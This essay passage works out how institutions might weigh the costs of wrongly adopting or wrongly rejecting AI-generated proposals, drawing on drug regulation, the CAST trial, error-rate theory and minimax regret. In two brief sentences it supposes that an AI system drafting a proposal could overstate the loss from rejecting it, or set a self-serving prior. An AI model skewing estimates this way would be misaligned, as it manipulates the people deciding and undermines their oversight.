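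The deadlines may also have done some harm. In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues examined drug approvals since 1993. Of 97 drugs that FDA approved in the two months before a deadline, 14% (about 14 drugs) later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% (about 6 drugs) of 216 others, the trade magazine MM+M reported. FDA published its own figures, which showed a smaller difference that could have been chance, and the researchers rechecked their work and stood by it, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found the same pattern in a richer dataset. Reviewers may take longer over doubtful drugs, which could explain some of the difference.

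The 1992 program shortened the FDA's review of applications, but companies still had to run the same trials, so neither side of this dispute bears directly on how much evidence to require. An institution can often gain from deciding faster on the evidence it has. Whether it would gain from accepting less evidence is a separate question, and the best-known example is a group of heart drugs.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

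A heart attack often leaves damaged muscle that sets off extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes. Studies of large populations had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to disturbed rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats very well, and doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s, expecting that patients with fewer extra beats would live longer.

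The drugs reached the market based on a surrogate outcome, the suppression of extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes how that happened, following a reconstruction by the philosopher Bennett Holman. FDA and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether trials should count deaths or only extra beats. The cardiologist who led the panel had support from several drug companies, and most of the speakers favored counting beats, which was cheaper. FDA accepted that measure, though several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients. Companies then had the same favorable results published several times and paid sympathetic researchers to teach other doctors.

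There had been at least one warning. In a small British trial of a related drug, lorcainide, researchers gave 48 patients the drug and 47 a placebo after suspected heart attacks. Severe rhythm disturbances became much rarer on the drug, but by the sixth week nine patients taking it had died, compared with one on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* notes that the researchers still called lorcainide an effective antiarrhythmic, because they had not designed the trial to study survival. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993.

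Researchers finally counted deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. It began in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a planned enrollment of 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. All had recently had a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded then entered the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. This design gave the theory its best chance, because everyone in the drug group had already shown the improvement that was supposed to save them.

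The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. In the final count, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that drug too because of excess deaths.

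Only the comparison with a placebo group revealed the harm. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so doctors had no milder symptoms to warn them. If a patient died on flecainide, the doctor would have seen what looked like a death from heart disease, and the patient's last heart recording might well have looked better than the first.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what went wrong. Jeremy Howick says the case proves that doctors shouldn't rely on reasoning from mechanism when they could run a trial. Holman replies that experts had disagreed about the mechanism all along, and that the companies made a disputed theory look settled. The two explanations are compatible, and both are relevant to the FDA's one-trial policy, under which knowledge of a drug's mechanism can sometimes replace a second trial.

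Doctors may also have overreacted to the result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving the drug to patients who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors also withheld it from people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial never studied. If some of those people would have benefited, doctors wrongly rejected the drug for them while correcting its mistaken adoption for others.

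### How often promising treatments and standard care fail

The arrhythmia drugs could be an exception, so it matters how often treatments disappoint when properly tested. FDA's *22 Case Studies*, published in January 2017, collects drugs, vaccines and devices that did well in mid-sized phase 2 trials but not in the larger phase 3 trials that followed. Fourteen failed to show the expected effectiveness, one proved unsafe, and seven failed on both counts. FDA chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and Brennan (2017), in *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and 3 Results Diverge*, notes that the agency did not try to explain why the results differed. The timing may have been deliberate, as BioPharma Dive pointed out that several critics of FDA's standards were then rumored candidates to lead the agency.

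*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail during or after their pivotal trials, mainly because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. Most of the failed trials never appear in journals. The failure rate gives some support to the officials who argued that one trial is now enough, since they assumed that a fair share of the drugs reaching pivotal trials are good. But these drugs had already passed laboratory work, animal tests and smaller human trials, and their makers believed in them enough to pay for a large trial. The water-backflow ordinance that ChatGPT wrote for Kingsland in about three minutes had been through no comparable screening.

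Standard care also has a record of failure. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than the one it replaced, or than doing less. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals. Vinay Prasad, a co-author, later helped announce the FDA's one-trial policy.

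Estimating how often established practices fail requires the number tested as well as the number reversed. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* gives both figures for leading cancer journals between 2009 and 2018. Of 1,542 randomized trials, 495 tested an established practice, and 64 of these (about 13%) counted as reversals.

The true rate for all established practice could be higher or lower. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, which would inflate the figure. A small trial can also miss a real benefit and make a good practice look useless. Systematic reviews, which combine evidence from several trials, confirmed only 20 of the 64 reversals, and 41 had no such review. But many practices that would fail a trial have never been tested in one.

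Experienced professionals can therefore adopt something ineffective and keep it for years, which is a reason both to question current practice and to ask for evidence before changing it.

### Why some errors go unnoticed

Seidman observes that the injuries a drug causes are more colorful and easier to trace than its benefits, so almost any approval can be made to look unwise. Parents could photograph a child whom thalidomide had harmed, and a newspaper could name the drug. In the years before rifampin arrived, several thousand Americans died of tuberculosis annually, but no one could say which of them the drug would have saved.

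Officials respond to this difference. Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, said that the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count. A congressional aide told Seidman that a hearing without press coverage was pointless, and deformed children attract more coverage than death rates. An official is therefore more likely to have to answer for wrongly approving a drug than for wrongly delaying one.

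FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs. Consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader argued at the time that the drug industry pushed for approvals far harder than advocates could push against them. Patients who organize, as people with AIDS did, can also draw attention to delays.

The arrhythmia drugs complicate the usual account further, because their victims were as anonymous as the victims of delay. They died of what heart patients normally die of, whereas thalidomide was conspicuous because the injury was so unusual. An official who fears blame will therefore be most cautious about strange harms, and may not be cautious enough about a treatment that slightly raises an ordinary risk. Most of the harm an AI proposal could do would be ordinary, such as a few more deaths among an ambulance service's 4,000 a year. An institution that waits for complaints would probably miss such harm.

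### Which AI proposals resemble a drug

Medicine's experience is a good guide only where a proposal can be tested and judged roughly as a drug can. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions that let drug approval work. The paper is about whether governments could license the most advanced AI models, but most of these conditions can also be applied to a single proposal.

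A regulator needs an identifiable product to approve and a firm that answers for it. It also needs tests that measure the risk. In medicine, this means that reviewers know the likely harms, such as liver damage, and that these harms occur often enough for statistics to be useful. Results from different patients must also be comparable so that they can be combined. Finally, the regulator must be able to see whether the firm ran its tests and whether anyone is selling an unapproved product. Carpenter and Ezell find that advanced AI models fit these conditions poorly. Users can modify a model after its release, the company that deploys it may not be the one that built it, and some of the possible harms have never occurred before.

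AI proposals vary much more than AI models do in how well they fit. The table applies three of the conditions to the examples so far.

| Proposal | Does it stay the same? | How often does it apply? | What could the institution measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start antibiotics at a lower test reading | Yes | To every patient with a suspected blood infection | Deaths and organ failure, within weeks |
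| New ambulance dispatch rule | Yes, if dispatchers follow it | To 200,000 calls a year | Deaths within 30 days |
| Inspect water valves by predicted wear | Yes, until someone updates the prediction | To every valve | Valve failures, which may be rare |
| Offer housing by predicted risk of homelessness | Yes, until someone updates the prediction | To every vacancy | Homelessness, over several years |
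| Data-center ordinance | Only partly, since officials grant permits and waivers | To a handful of applications | Noise, water use and investment, with nothing to compare them with |

The antibiotic rule is much like a drug, because it is a fixed instruction that many doctors can apply to many similar patients, and a hospital already records the outcome. Much of the evidence from one hospital would apply to another, though not all of it if their patients or laboratories differ. The dispatch rule is nearly as similar to a drug, but sending an ambulance to one caller leaves fewer for the next. The problem is worse in housing, because each household that moves up the list pushes another down, so a study that followed only the households that gained would exaggerate the benefit.

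A rule written by an AI system also differs from a system that decides each case itself. Once the ambulance service has a written dispatch rule, the rule stays as it was when tested. If software chooses the ambulance and its supplier updates it every few months, the service could end up using a version nobody has tested. Unlike pills, modified models have this problem, which Carpenter and Ezell describe.

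The ordinance meets the fewest conditions. A council passes it once, in one place, and may see two or three applications in a decade. Neighboring towns copy each other, so a state could in principle compare the towns that adopted a rule with those that didn't. But the copies diverge quickly, as DeKalb County's and Kingsland's did, and two towns with almost the same text can still enforce it differently if officials can grant waivers.

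Most offices also fail to meet the condition about visible testing. A drug company has to tell the FDA about a drug before giving it to patients in a trial, so the agency knows which trials are under way. But a staff member can ask a chatbot for ten versions of a rule and show the council only one.

The estimates of lives lost to delay don't help with a rule of this kind either, because they depend on thousands of patients waiting for the same drug. Any estimate of the harm from waiting has to use local facts. In Kingsland, the main risk was that a developer would apply while the old code was still in force. The council might have dealt with that risk by pausing new applications for a few months while someone checked the draft.

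## Calculating the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The losses from false adoption and false rejection determine the adoption threshold, the probability of success above which adopting a proposal has a lower expected loss than rejecting it.

### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is better than established practice. Let *A* be the loss from a false adoption and *R* the loss from a false rejection, in the same units. An institution that adopts the proposal loses *A* if the proposal turns out to be worse, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. An institution that rejects the proposal loses *R* if it was in fact better, so its expected loss is *pR*. Adopting has the lower expected loss when

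(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *R*), and dividing by *A* + *R* gives

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. For the ambulance service's new dispatch rule, wrongly adopting it would lose 200 lives a year and wrongly rejecting it would lose 400, so the threshold is 200/(200 + 400), or one third. If the rule has a 40% chance of working, the service should adopt it even though it is more likely to do harm than good, because on average it would save 160 lives a year (40% of 400) and lose 120 (60% of 200).

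The formula still holds when proposals can succeed or fail by different amounts, if *A* is the average loss from adopting a proposal when it is worse and *R* is the average loss from rejecting it when it is better. It compares only adopting and rejecting on the current evidence, so it does not determine whether to run a test first.

### Reversibility and the strength of evidence

Those figures assume that either mistake would last a year. Suppose instead that the service would keep a bad rule for five years, because it had bought software and retrained its dispatchers, but would review a rejected rule after one. A false adoption would then lose 1,000 lives, and a false rejection would still lose 400. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,400, or about 71%, even though the evidence about the rule hasn't changed.

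The service can work out how much evidence it needs from the threshold and a prior probability, which is its estimate of the chance that the new rule is better before it sees any evidence about that particular rule. Suppose that about one in five earlier dispatch rules of this kind turned out better than the rule it replaced. The prior probability is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the observed results are if the rule works than if it fails. Reaching the threshold of one third, or odds of 1 to 2, therefore takes evidence that favors the rule 2 to 1. Reaching the 71% threshold, or odds of 2.5 to 1, takes evidence that favors it 10 to 1.

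| A bad rule lasts | A rejected rule waits | *A* | *R* | Threshold | Evidence needed from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 200 | 400 | 33% | 2 to 1 |
| 5 years | 1 year | 1,000 | 400 | 71% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 1 year | 50 | 400 | 11% | None |

In the last row, the prior alone is enough to justify adoption. But the three months must be the time the service would actually take to notice the harm and withdraw the rule, because the legal power to reverse it doesn't help callers if nobody can tell that it is killing them.

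Leaving things as they are is not always the cautious course, because adopting a proposal is sometimes easier to reverse than rejecting it. Kingsland's council was able to rescind its data-center ordinance within months, but it could hardly have removed a data center already built under the old code. If the ordinance would have restrained a harmful project, rejecting it would have been harder to undo than adopting it by mistake.

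Evidence of 10 to 1 is stronger than it may sound. According to a calculation that Machete (2026) examines in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, a trial result that only just reaches the 5% significance level favors a real effect over no effect by a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 up to 3.4 to 1. That would meet the first bar in the table but fall well short of the second. Machete objects that significance tests control error rates and do not measure how strongly data favor one hypothesis over another, and that such ratios depend on the prior probability the analyst assigns to an effect of exactly zero. Both objections are fair, but an institution choosing between two rules needs some measure of relative support, and the significance level alone doesn't provide one.

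### What conventional error rates assume

Medical trials usually use a significance level of 5%, or 2.5% when testing only for benefit, and a target power of 80% or 90%. Anyone who adopts a treatment when it passes such a test, and rejects it otherwise, is making an assumption about *A* and *R*, usually without knowing it.

*Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) gives an invented example in which patients with a usually fatal cancer live one year on average with the standard treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years, and researchers who don't know which run a trial with a 5% significance level and 80% power. If the new treatment is worse, it has a 5% chance of passing the trial, and each patient then loses eight months. If it is better, it has a 20% chance of failing, and each patient then loses four years. The trial's error rate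 is therefore four times as high for the mistake with the larger loss.

Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 12 days per patient if the new treatment is worse and nearly ten months if it is better. In the threshold formula, *A* is two thirds of a year and *R* is four years, so doctors should adopt the treatment once its probability of being better exceeds one in seven. Manski chose extreme numbers, and few real treatments offer a fivefold gain. But the same imbalance exists in milder form wherever researchers use the standard error rates without considering how much harm each error would do. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) adds that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for choosing these rates.

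The imbalance can also go in the other direction, and a formula in Grieve's *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) gives the imbalance a given test implies. Grieve traces the idea to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, who proposed in the 1960s and 1970s that researchers should choose the pair of error rates with the lowest weighted sum. In one of Grieve's examples, a trial for restless legs syndrome has 64 patients in each group. If a false adoption is three times as serious as a false rejection, and the drug is as likely to work as not, the best significance level is 3.6%, with 85% power.

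Solving the formula for the ratio of harms shows that the usual 2.5% significance level is best for this trial only if a false adoption is about 4.7 times as bad as a false rejection, which corresponds to an adoption threshold of 82%. In a larger trial with 95% power, the same level is best if a false adoption is about 1.8 times as bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 64%. It is hard to believe that anyone holds both views about the same drug. The implied ratio changes with the number of patients, which suggests that nobody chose it deliberately.

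### Fitting the significance level to the disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is the most detailed attempt to calculate the threshold from the losses from each error. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) describes the method in full.

They measure both losses on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). For a false rejection, the loss per patient is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from American figures on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For a false adoption, the loss is the average burden of side effects from medical treatment, which they set at 0.07 for every disease. They add two losses from the trial itself: participants may take a useless drug, and every extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. They assume the drug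 has a 50% prior chance of working, then look for the trial size and significance level that together minimize the expected loss.

The table shows four of their 25 diseases. The last column applies the threshold formula to the same losses.

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each group | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
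| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

The best level is looser than the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. At the 27.9% level for pancreatic cancer, about 22% of the drugs that passed would be useless under the model's assumptions.

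The strict level for prostate cancer comes more from the trial's size than from fear of approving bad drugs. With over 2,400 patients in each group, a trial can reject almost all useless drugs and still approve 98% of good ones. Even if the two losses were equal, the best level for a trial of that size would be about 1.5%.

The published article reaches the same conclusion as the 2015 version but gives ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Grieve's summary of the 2019 model mentions a limit on the trial's power that the 2015 model did not have, which may explain some of the change.

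The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The model sets the loss from rejecting a good drug equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured everyone, yet it assumes the drug improves the measured outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation, a small effect. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two losses would be about equal, and the adoption threshold would rise from 9% to 50%. The prior matters nearly as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it from 50% to 60% moves the best significance level for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, which gives a useless drug about an even chance of passing.

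Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, based the losses on patients' preferences instead. In a survey, people with heart failure had chosen between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. Their choices showed how much extra risk of death or complications they would accept for another year of life or for easier movement. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best significance level was 3.2%, close to the usual 2.5%. For riskier devices, or for patients who disliked risk more, it could fall below 2.5%. Device makers and the FDA paid for the work, and several authors worked for those companies, so some readers might have expected a looser threshold.

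The FDA already uses its judgment to loosen its standard for patients who have run out of options, but UCLA Anderson Review notes that the agency has trouble explaining why the standard differs from case to case. If the agency stated the loss it assigns to each of the two errors, it would at least have an explanation that others could check.

### Choosing without an agreed prior

All these calculations need a prior, and people who disagree about a proposal will often disagree about the prior too. In draft guidance summarized in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the FDA asks companies to state and justify their prior before the trial begins. The statistician Andrew Gelman welcomed the draft in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026). One reader replied that a company with a drug to sell has a conflict of interest and that the regulator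 should choose the prior. Gelman thought it acceptable for the company to choose if it had to defend its choice, since companies already choose the effect size on which they plan a trial. An AI system that supplied both the proposal and the prior would have the same conflict, and a council is much less able than the FDA to challenge the prior.

Manski's answer is a criterion called minimax regret, which needs no prior. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice the institution could have made had it known the truth. The institution works out the largest regret each option could lead to, and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. For the ambulance service, the largest regret is 200 lives from adopting and 400 from rejecting, so it adopts. If a bad rule would last five years, the figures are 1,000 and 400, so it rejects. When the choice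 is all or nothing and there are no new data, this is the same as setting the prior at 50%. (If the service could split its calls between the two rules, minimax regret would put two thirds of them under the new one.)

An older criterion, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The old dispatch rule leads to 4,000 deaths a year and the new one might lead to 4,200, so an institution using maximin would keep the old rule, even if the new one might also save 3,000 lives. It would reject any proposal that could be even slightly worse than a present practice whose performance it knows. Much of what people call precaution seems to work this way.

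With trial data, regret is the chance of making the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from it. The table applies this to Manski's cancer example. The first two rows are Manski's, and the third is the best a trial of the same size could do.

| Significance level | Chance of missing a better treatment | Regret if the old treatment is better | Regret if the new one is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.03 years | 0.80 years |
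| 20% | 5% | 0.13 years | 0.20 years |
| About 23% | About 4% | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

Swapping the two conventional error rates cuts the largest regret from 0.80 years to 0.20 and, by the usual sample-size formula, requires no extra patients. In more ordinary cases, Manski finds that simply choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial comes close to minimizing the largest regret. With 145 patients in each group and a success-or-failure outcome, this rule's largest regret is one percentage point of success. A conventional test's is five points, because using it so often means keeping the old treatment when the new one is moderately better.

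Minimax regret is weak because it depends on which outcomes the institution counts as possible. If somebody suggests that the new dispatch software might crash on New Year's Eve and cause 1,000 deaths, the largest regret from adopting becomes 1,000 and the service has to reject the rule, however improbable the crash. Anyone can therefore block a proposal by imagining a bad enough outcome, or get it adopted by imagining a good enough one. The criterion also doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of. When there is an adequate record of how similar proposals turned out, a prior based on it is the better guide.

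### Objections to the calculation

Many people would say that the losses are too uncertain or too contested to use in a calculation. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer and a company worried about lawsuits put very different values on the same side effect. In Kingsland, the council would have to weigh noise and water against jobs and tax revenue, and people would disagree even about which units to use.

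But the losses are part of the decision even if no one estimates them, as the restless legs trial shows. People also don't need to agree on exact numbers. Suppose critics' estimates of the lives lost to a bad dispatch rule range from 100 to 400 a year, while everyone agrees that rejecting a good rule would lose 400. The threshold then lies between 20% and 50%. If the evidence gives the rule an 80% chance of working, it passes under any of these estimates. If the chance is 35%, the decision depends on how many lives a bad rule would lose, so the service knows to study that number further.

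A more serious worry is that interested parties will skew the estimates. An AI system that drafts a proposal can easily overstate the loss from rejecting it. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others advise on the losses while the FDA keeps the final decision, so that no single party can manipulate the process. Similarly, a council could have someone other than the proposer set *A* and *R* before anyone sees the results.

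Changing the bar also changes which proposals people submit. HeadSalon's *FDA让你死得更安全*, a Chinese translation of an American essay on the 2015 paper, objects that the model takes the supply of new drugs as given. Larger trials cost more, so companies develop fewer drugs, and a strict standard does more harm than the model suggests.

*Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov, 2012) also gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. It defends conventional tests for cases in which the proposer gains from approval even if the innovation is harmful, knows more than the regulator about its quality, and pays for the trial. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. At a 2.5% significance level, testing a drug that the company knows to be useless brings in $25 million on average, which is less than the trial costs. At 27.9%, it brings in $279 million.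 Companies would then have reason to test useless drugs, and the 50% prior that justified the looser level would no longer be accurate.

Which of the two effects is larger depends on what testing costs and who pays. Tetenov's deterrent works only if a proposer with a bad idea loses money by testing it. But most AI proposals cost almost nothing to produce, and the hospital or council would usually pay for the trial. A strict test would therefore screen out bad proposals without discouraging anyone from submitting them, and the prior could fall far as the number of proposals grows.

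The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the formula adds up gains and losses across everyone, so a dispatch rule that saves 400 lives counts the same as one that saves 500 people in the city and kills 100 in the countryside. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge the problem of weighing small benefits to many people against terrible harm to a few. Gelman makes the related point that effects differ between people and places, so asking whether a treatment "works" can be misleading.

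A partial solution is to calculate the threshold separately for groups that the institution can identify in advance. If the rural callers would do worse, the service can keep the old rule for them. This works only if the trial includes enough rural callers to show the difference, and it fails where one rule has to cover everybody. A community may also refuse a change that would save 500 people but cause 100 others to die, even though fewer people would die overall. That is a judgment about fairness, and the formula can only be used to estimate how many more people would die as a result.

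### Whether established practice deserves an extra margin

Under the formula, a practice gets no advantage from being established. Many people think it should, and would require a proposal to exceed the threshold by some margin.

The best-known argument for this is Edmund Burke's. He held in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that old institutions contain the experience of many generations, and that one person's reasoning is a poor substitute for it. The argument applies less clearly to a language model, which has learned from more writing than any person could read. But much of the knowledge an ambulance service depends on is not in writing. An experienced dispatcher may know that a certain bridge floods and never have had a reason to record it.

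G. K. Chesterton made a narrower point in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton replies that the reformer must first find out why someone put it there. Similarly, an ambulance may be kept at a remote station for the day the bridge floods. Because it stands idle most of the day, it looks like waste in the records, and a system that optimizes average response time would move it. Chesterton's demand is reasonable and usually takes only a few conversations to meet. It is met once the service knows the reason, and the service can then judge whether that reason still holds.

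Both arguments assume that bad practices would have died out by now. That is plausible where failure is quick and obvious, as with a dispatch rule that sent ambulances to the wrong towns. It is much less plausible where a practice does slight or invisible harm, or no good, as with the unproven drugs that doctors prescribed for years before the FDA reviewed them. Burke's argument is therefore a reason to set a lower prior only for proposals that would replace a well-tested practice.

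Switching costs are easier to account for, because the formula can include them. If switching causes a loss of *C* whether or not the new rule is better, the threshold becomes (*A* + *C*)/(*A* + *R*). Suppose confusion during the first weeks of the new dispatch rule would cause 50 deaths. The threshold then rises from 33% to 250/600, or 42%.

Consent is harder to quantify. A family that has waited eight years for public housing has planned around the waiting list, and allocating homes by predicted risk would break what they reasonably saw as a promise. But the people who die each year under the old rule never agreed to it either. A public hearing, fair notice or a transition period for families already on the list would do more to respect consent than a stricter statistical test. Some people also believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Officials who agree can give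 more weight to deaths caused by the new rule. If they count those deaths double, *A* becomes 400 and the threshold becomes 50%.

But a good deal of evidence shows that people prefer what they already have simply because they have it. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser called this status quo bias in 1988, when they published experiments in which people chose an option more often if it was presented as the existing arrangement. People in institutions also fear blame, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, count this fear among the reasons the FDA gives far too much weight to harm it causes by acting.

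*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a paper on the ethics of raising human intelligence, proposes a way to detect status quo bias. People who object to changing a quantity in either direction should explain why its present value is the best one. Suppose a hospital ward starts antibiotics at a certain test reading, an AI system proposes a lower reading, and the doctors object. If they would also object to a higher one, they need a reason to think the current reading is about right, such as a trial that compared several readings, and not just the fact that it was in the manual when they arrived.

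The test works less well when a proposal has no opposite, as when a risk score would replace a waiting list. A rough substitute is to imagine that the housing office had used the risk score for ten years and someone now proposed the waiting list. Anyone who would keep the score in that case and the list in this one is defending whichever system came first. That can still be rational, and Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons for it, including the cost of transition, the risk of unforeseen effects, and long adaptation that has already tuned the current value.

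Those explanations largely repeat Burke's argument and the switching costs, which the calculation already includes. Accumulated experience and the chance of hidden harm lower *p* or raise *A*, and *C* is the cost of changing over. An institution that includes them and then adds a margin for caution counts them twice. A service that starts from a 20% prior because most earlier dispatch rules failed has already been cautious. If it then insisted on 95% certainty where the losses justify 42%, it would need evidence favoring the new rule by 76 to 1 instead of about 3 to 1. A margin makes more sense for an institution that can't estimate these quantities, as a small council often can't. Even then, the institution should state the margin as a number that people can challenge, because an unstated margin will tend to grow with the fear of blame.

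## Deciding how much testing a given proposal needs

Few institutions will estimate *A* and *R* for every proposal they receive, and many proposals aren't worth the effort. An institution can sort them faster by asking five questions in order:

1. Can someone check outright that the proposal is better?
2. How bad is the worst plausible result?
3. How many people would the change reach at once?
4. How fast could the institution undo it?
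5. How soon would its effects show?

Questions 2 to 5 give a rough estimate of *A*, the loss from a false adoption. That loss is the harm to each person, multiplied by the number of people and by the time a bad change stays in force. The time in force is the time the institution takes to notice the harm plus the time it takes to reverse the change.

Suppose the ambulance service gives every caller the harmful version of its new dispatch rule, which causes 200 extra deaths a year. In six months, there would be about 100 deaths on top of the usual 2,000. Chance alone moves a six-month count by more than 45 about one time in three, so the service could hardly be sure of a problem much sooner. If it then took a month to restore the old rule, the new one would have caused about 117 extra deaths, and an instant reversal would have prevented only 17 of them.

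A result counts as plausible only if someone can explain how it would happen or point to a similar case. The questions don't cover *R*, so the institution should ask separately what it loses for each month it waits.

### Proposals that someone can check outright

In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering nine new schemes for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message. One of them, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the strength of HAWK's keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

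People could check the attack on the HAWK signature scheme without trusting the model, because they could run the code themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic released code that attacks HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme that its designers had published as a target. On a large server, the code should recover a working key in under four hours. It then signs a message with that key and confirms the signature with NIST's reference software. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

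The withdrawal was less sudden than the dates suggest, because Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June. The code demonstrates the attack only on the small version. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack, so the designers had to judge the threat to those from the mathematics. Larger keys would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that a secure HAWK is still possible but would no longer be competitive.

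Most results are harder to check, even in mathematics. Anthropic published a second finding that day, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack is far too large to run. Claude found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that models are even better at producing results that merely look real. A proof that a computer can verify helps, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

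HAWK was also an easy case because Claude had found a fault. A working attack shows that a scheme is weaker than its designers thought, but no single test could have shown that HAWK was secure. Likewise, a flaw in a rule is often easier to confirm than the benefit of replacing it. Once someone had pointed out the flaw in Estonia's gambling law that let online casinos escape tax, a lawyer could confirm it by reading the text, but could only predict whether a replacement would raise more money.

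A sentencing or welfare rule rests on a prediction about how people will behave. If an AI system proposes shorter sentences for offenders with a low predicted risk, the result depends on what those offenders do over several years, and nobody will see what the same people would have done after longer sentences. Officials can still check parts of such a proposal directly, such as whether it fits the statute and whether the cases it cites exist. In Kingsland, officials could have found from the zoning code that the city had no heavy industrial district. These checks take little effort and should come first, but a proposal can pass all of them and still do harm.

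### Four proposals, sorted

The table sorts the HAWK withdrawal and three invented proposals. Under the welfare rule, an agency would automatically stop a benefit whenever a claimant's stated income differed from tax records.

| Proposal | Can someone check it outright? | Worst plausible result | Reach at once | Time to undo | Time for effects to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw HAWK | Yes | One fewer candidate | Nobody, since HAWK was not in use | Possibly long | None needed |
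| Inspect water valves by predicted wear | No | A neglected valve fails and a street loses water | A few streets | A day | Years, because failures are rare |
| New ambulance dispatch rule | No | 200 extra deaths a year | Every caller | Weeks | Six months or more |
| Stop benefits when income records differ | Only the matching of records | Families entitled to the money lose their homes | Every claimant with a mismatch | Days for payments, never for some evictions | Weeks for complaints, months for appeals |

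HAWK needed no further testing once the designers had confirmed the attack. The valve proposal needs very little testing. Its effects would take years to show, which would be alarming if the harm were serious, but here the utility can cap the time any valve goes without inspection. It might also keep the valves that serve a hospital on the fixed inspection round, since a failure there could do much more harm.

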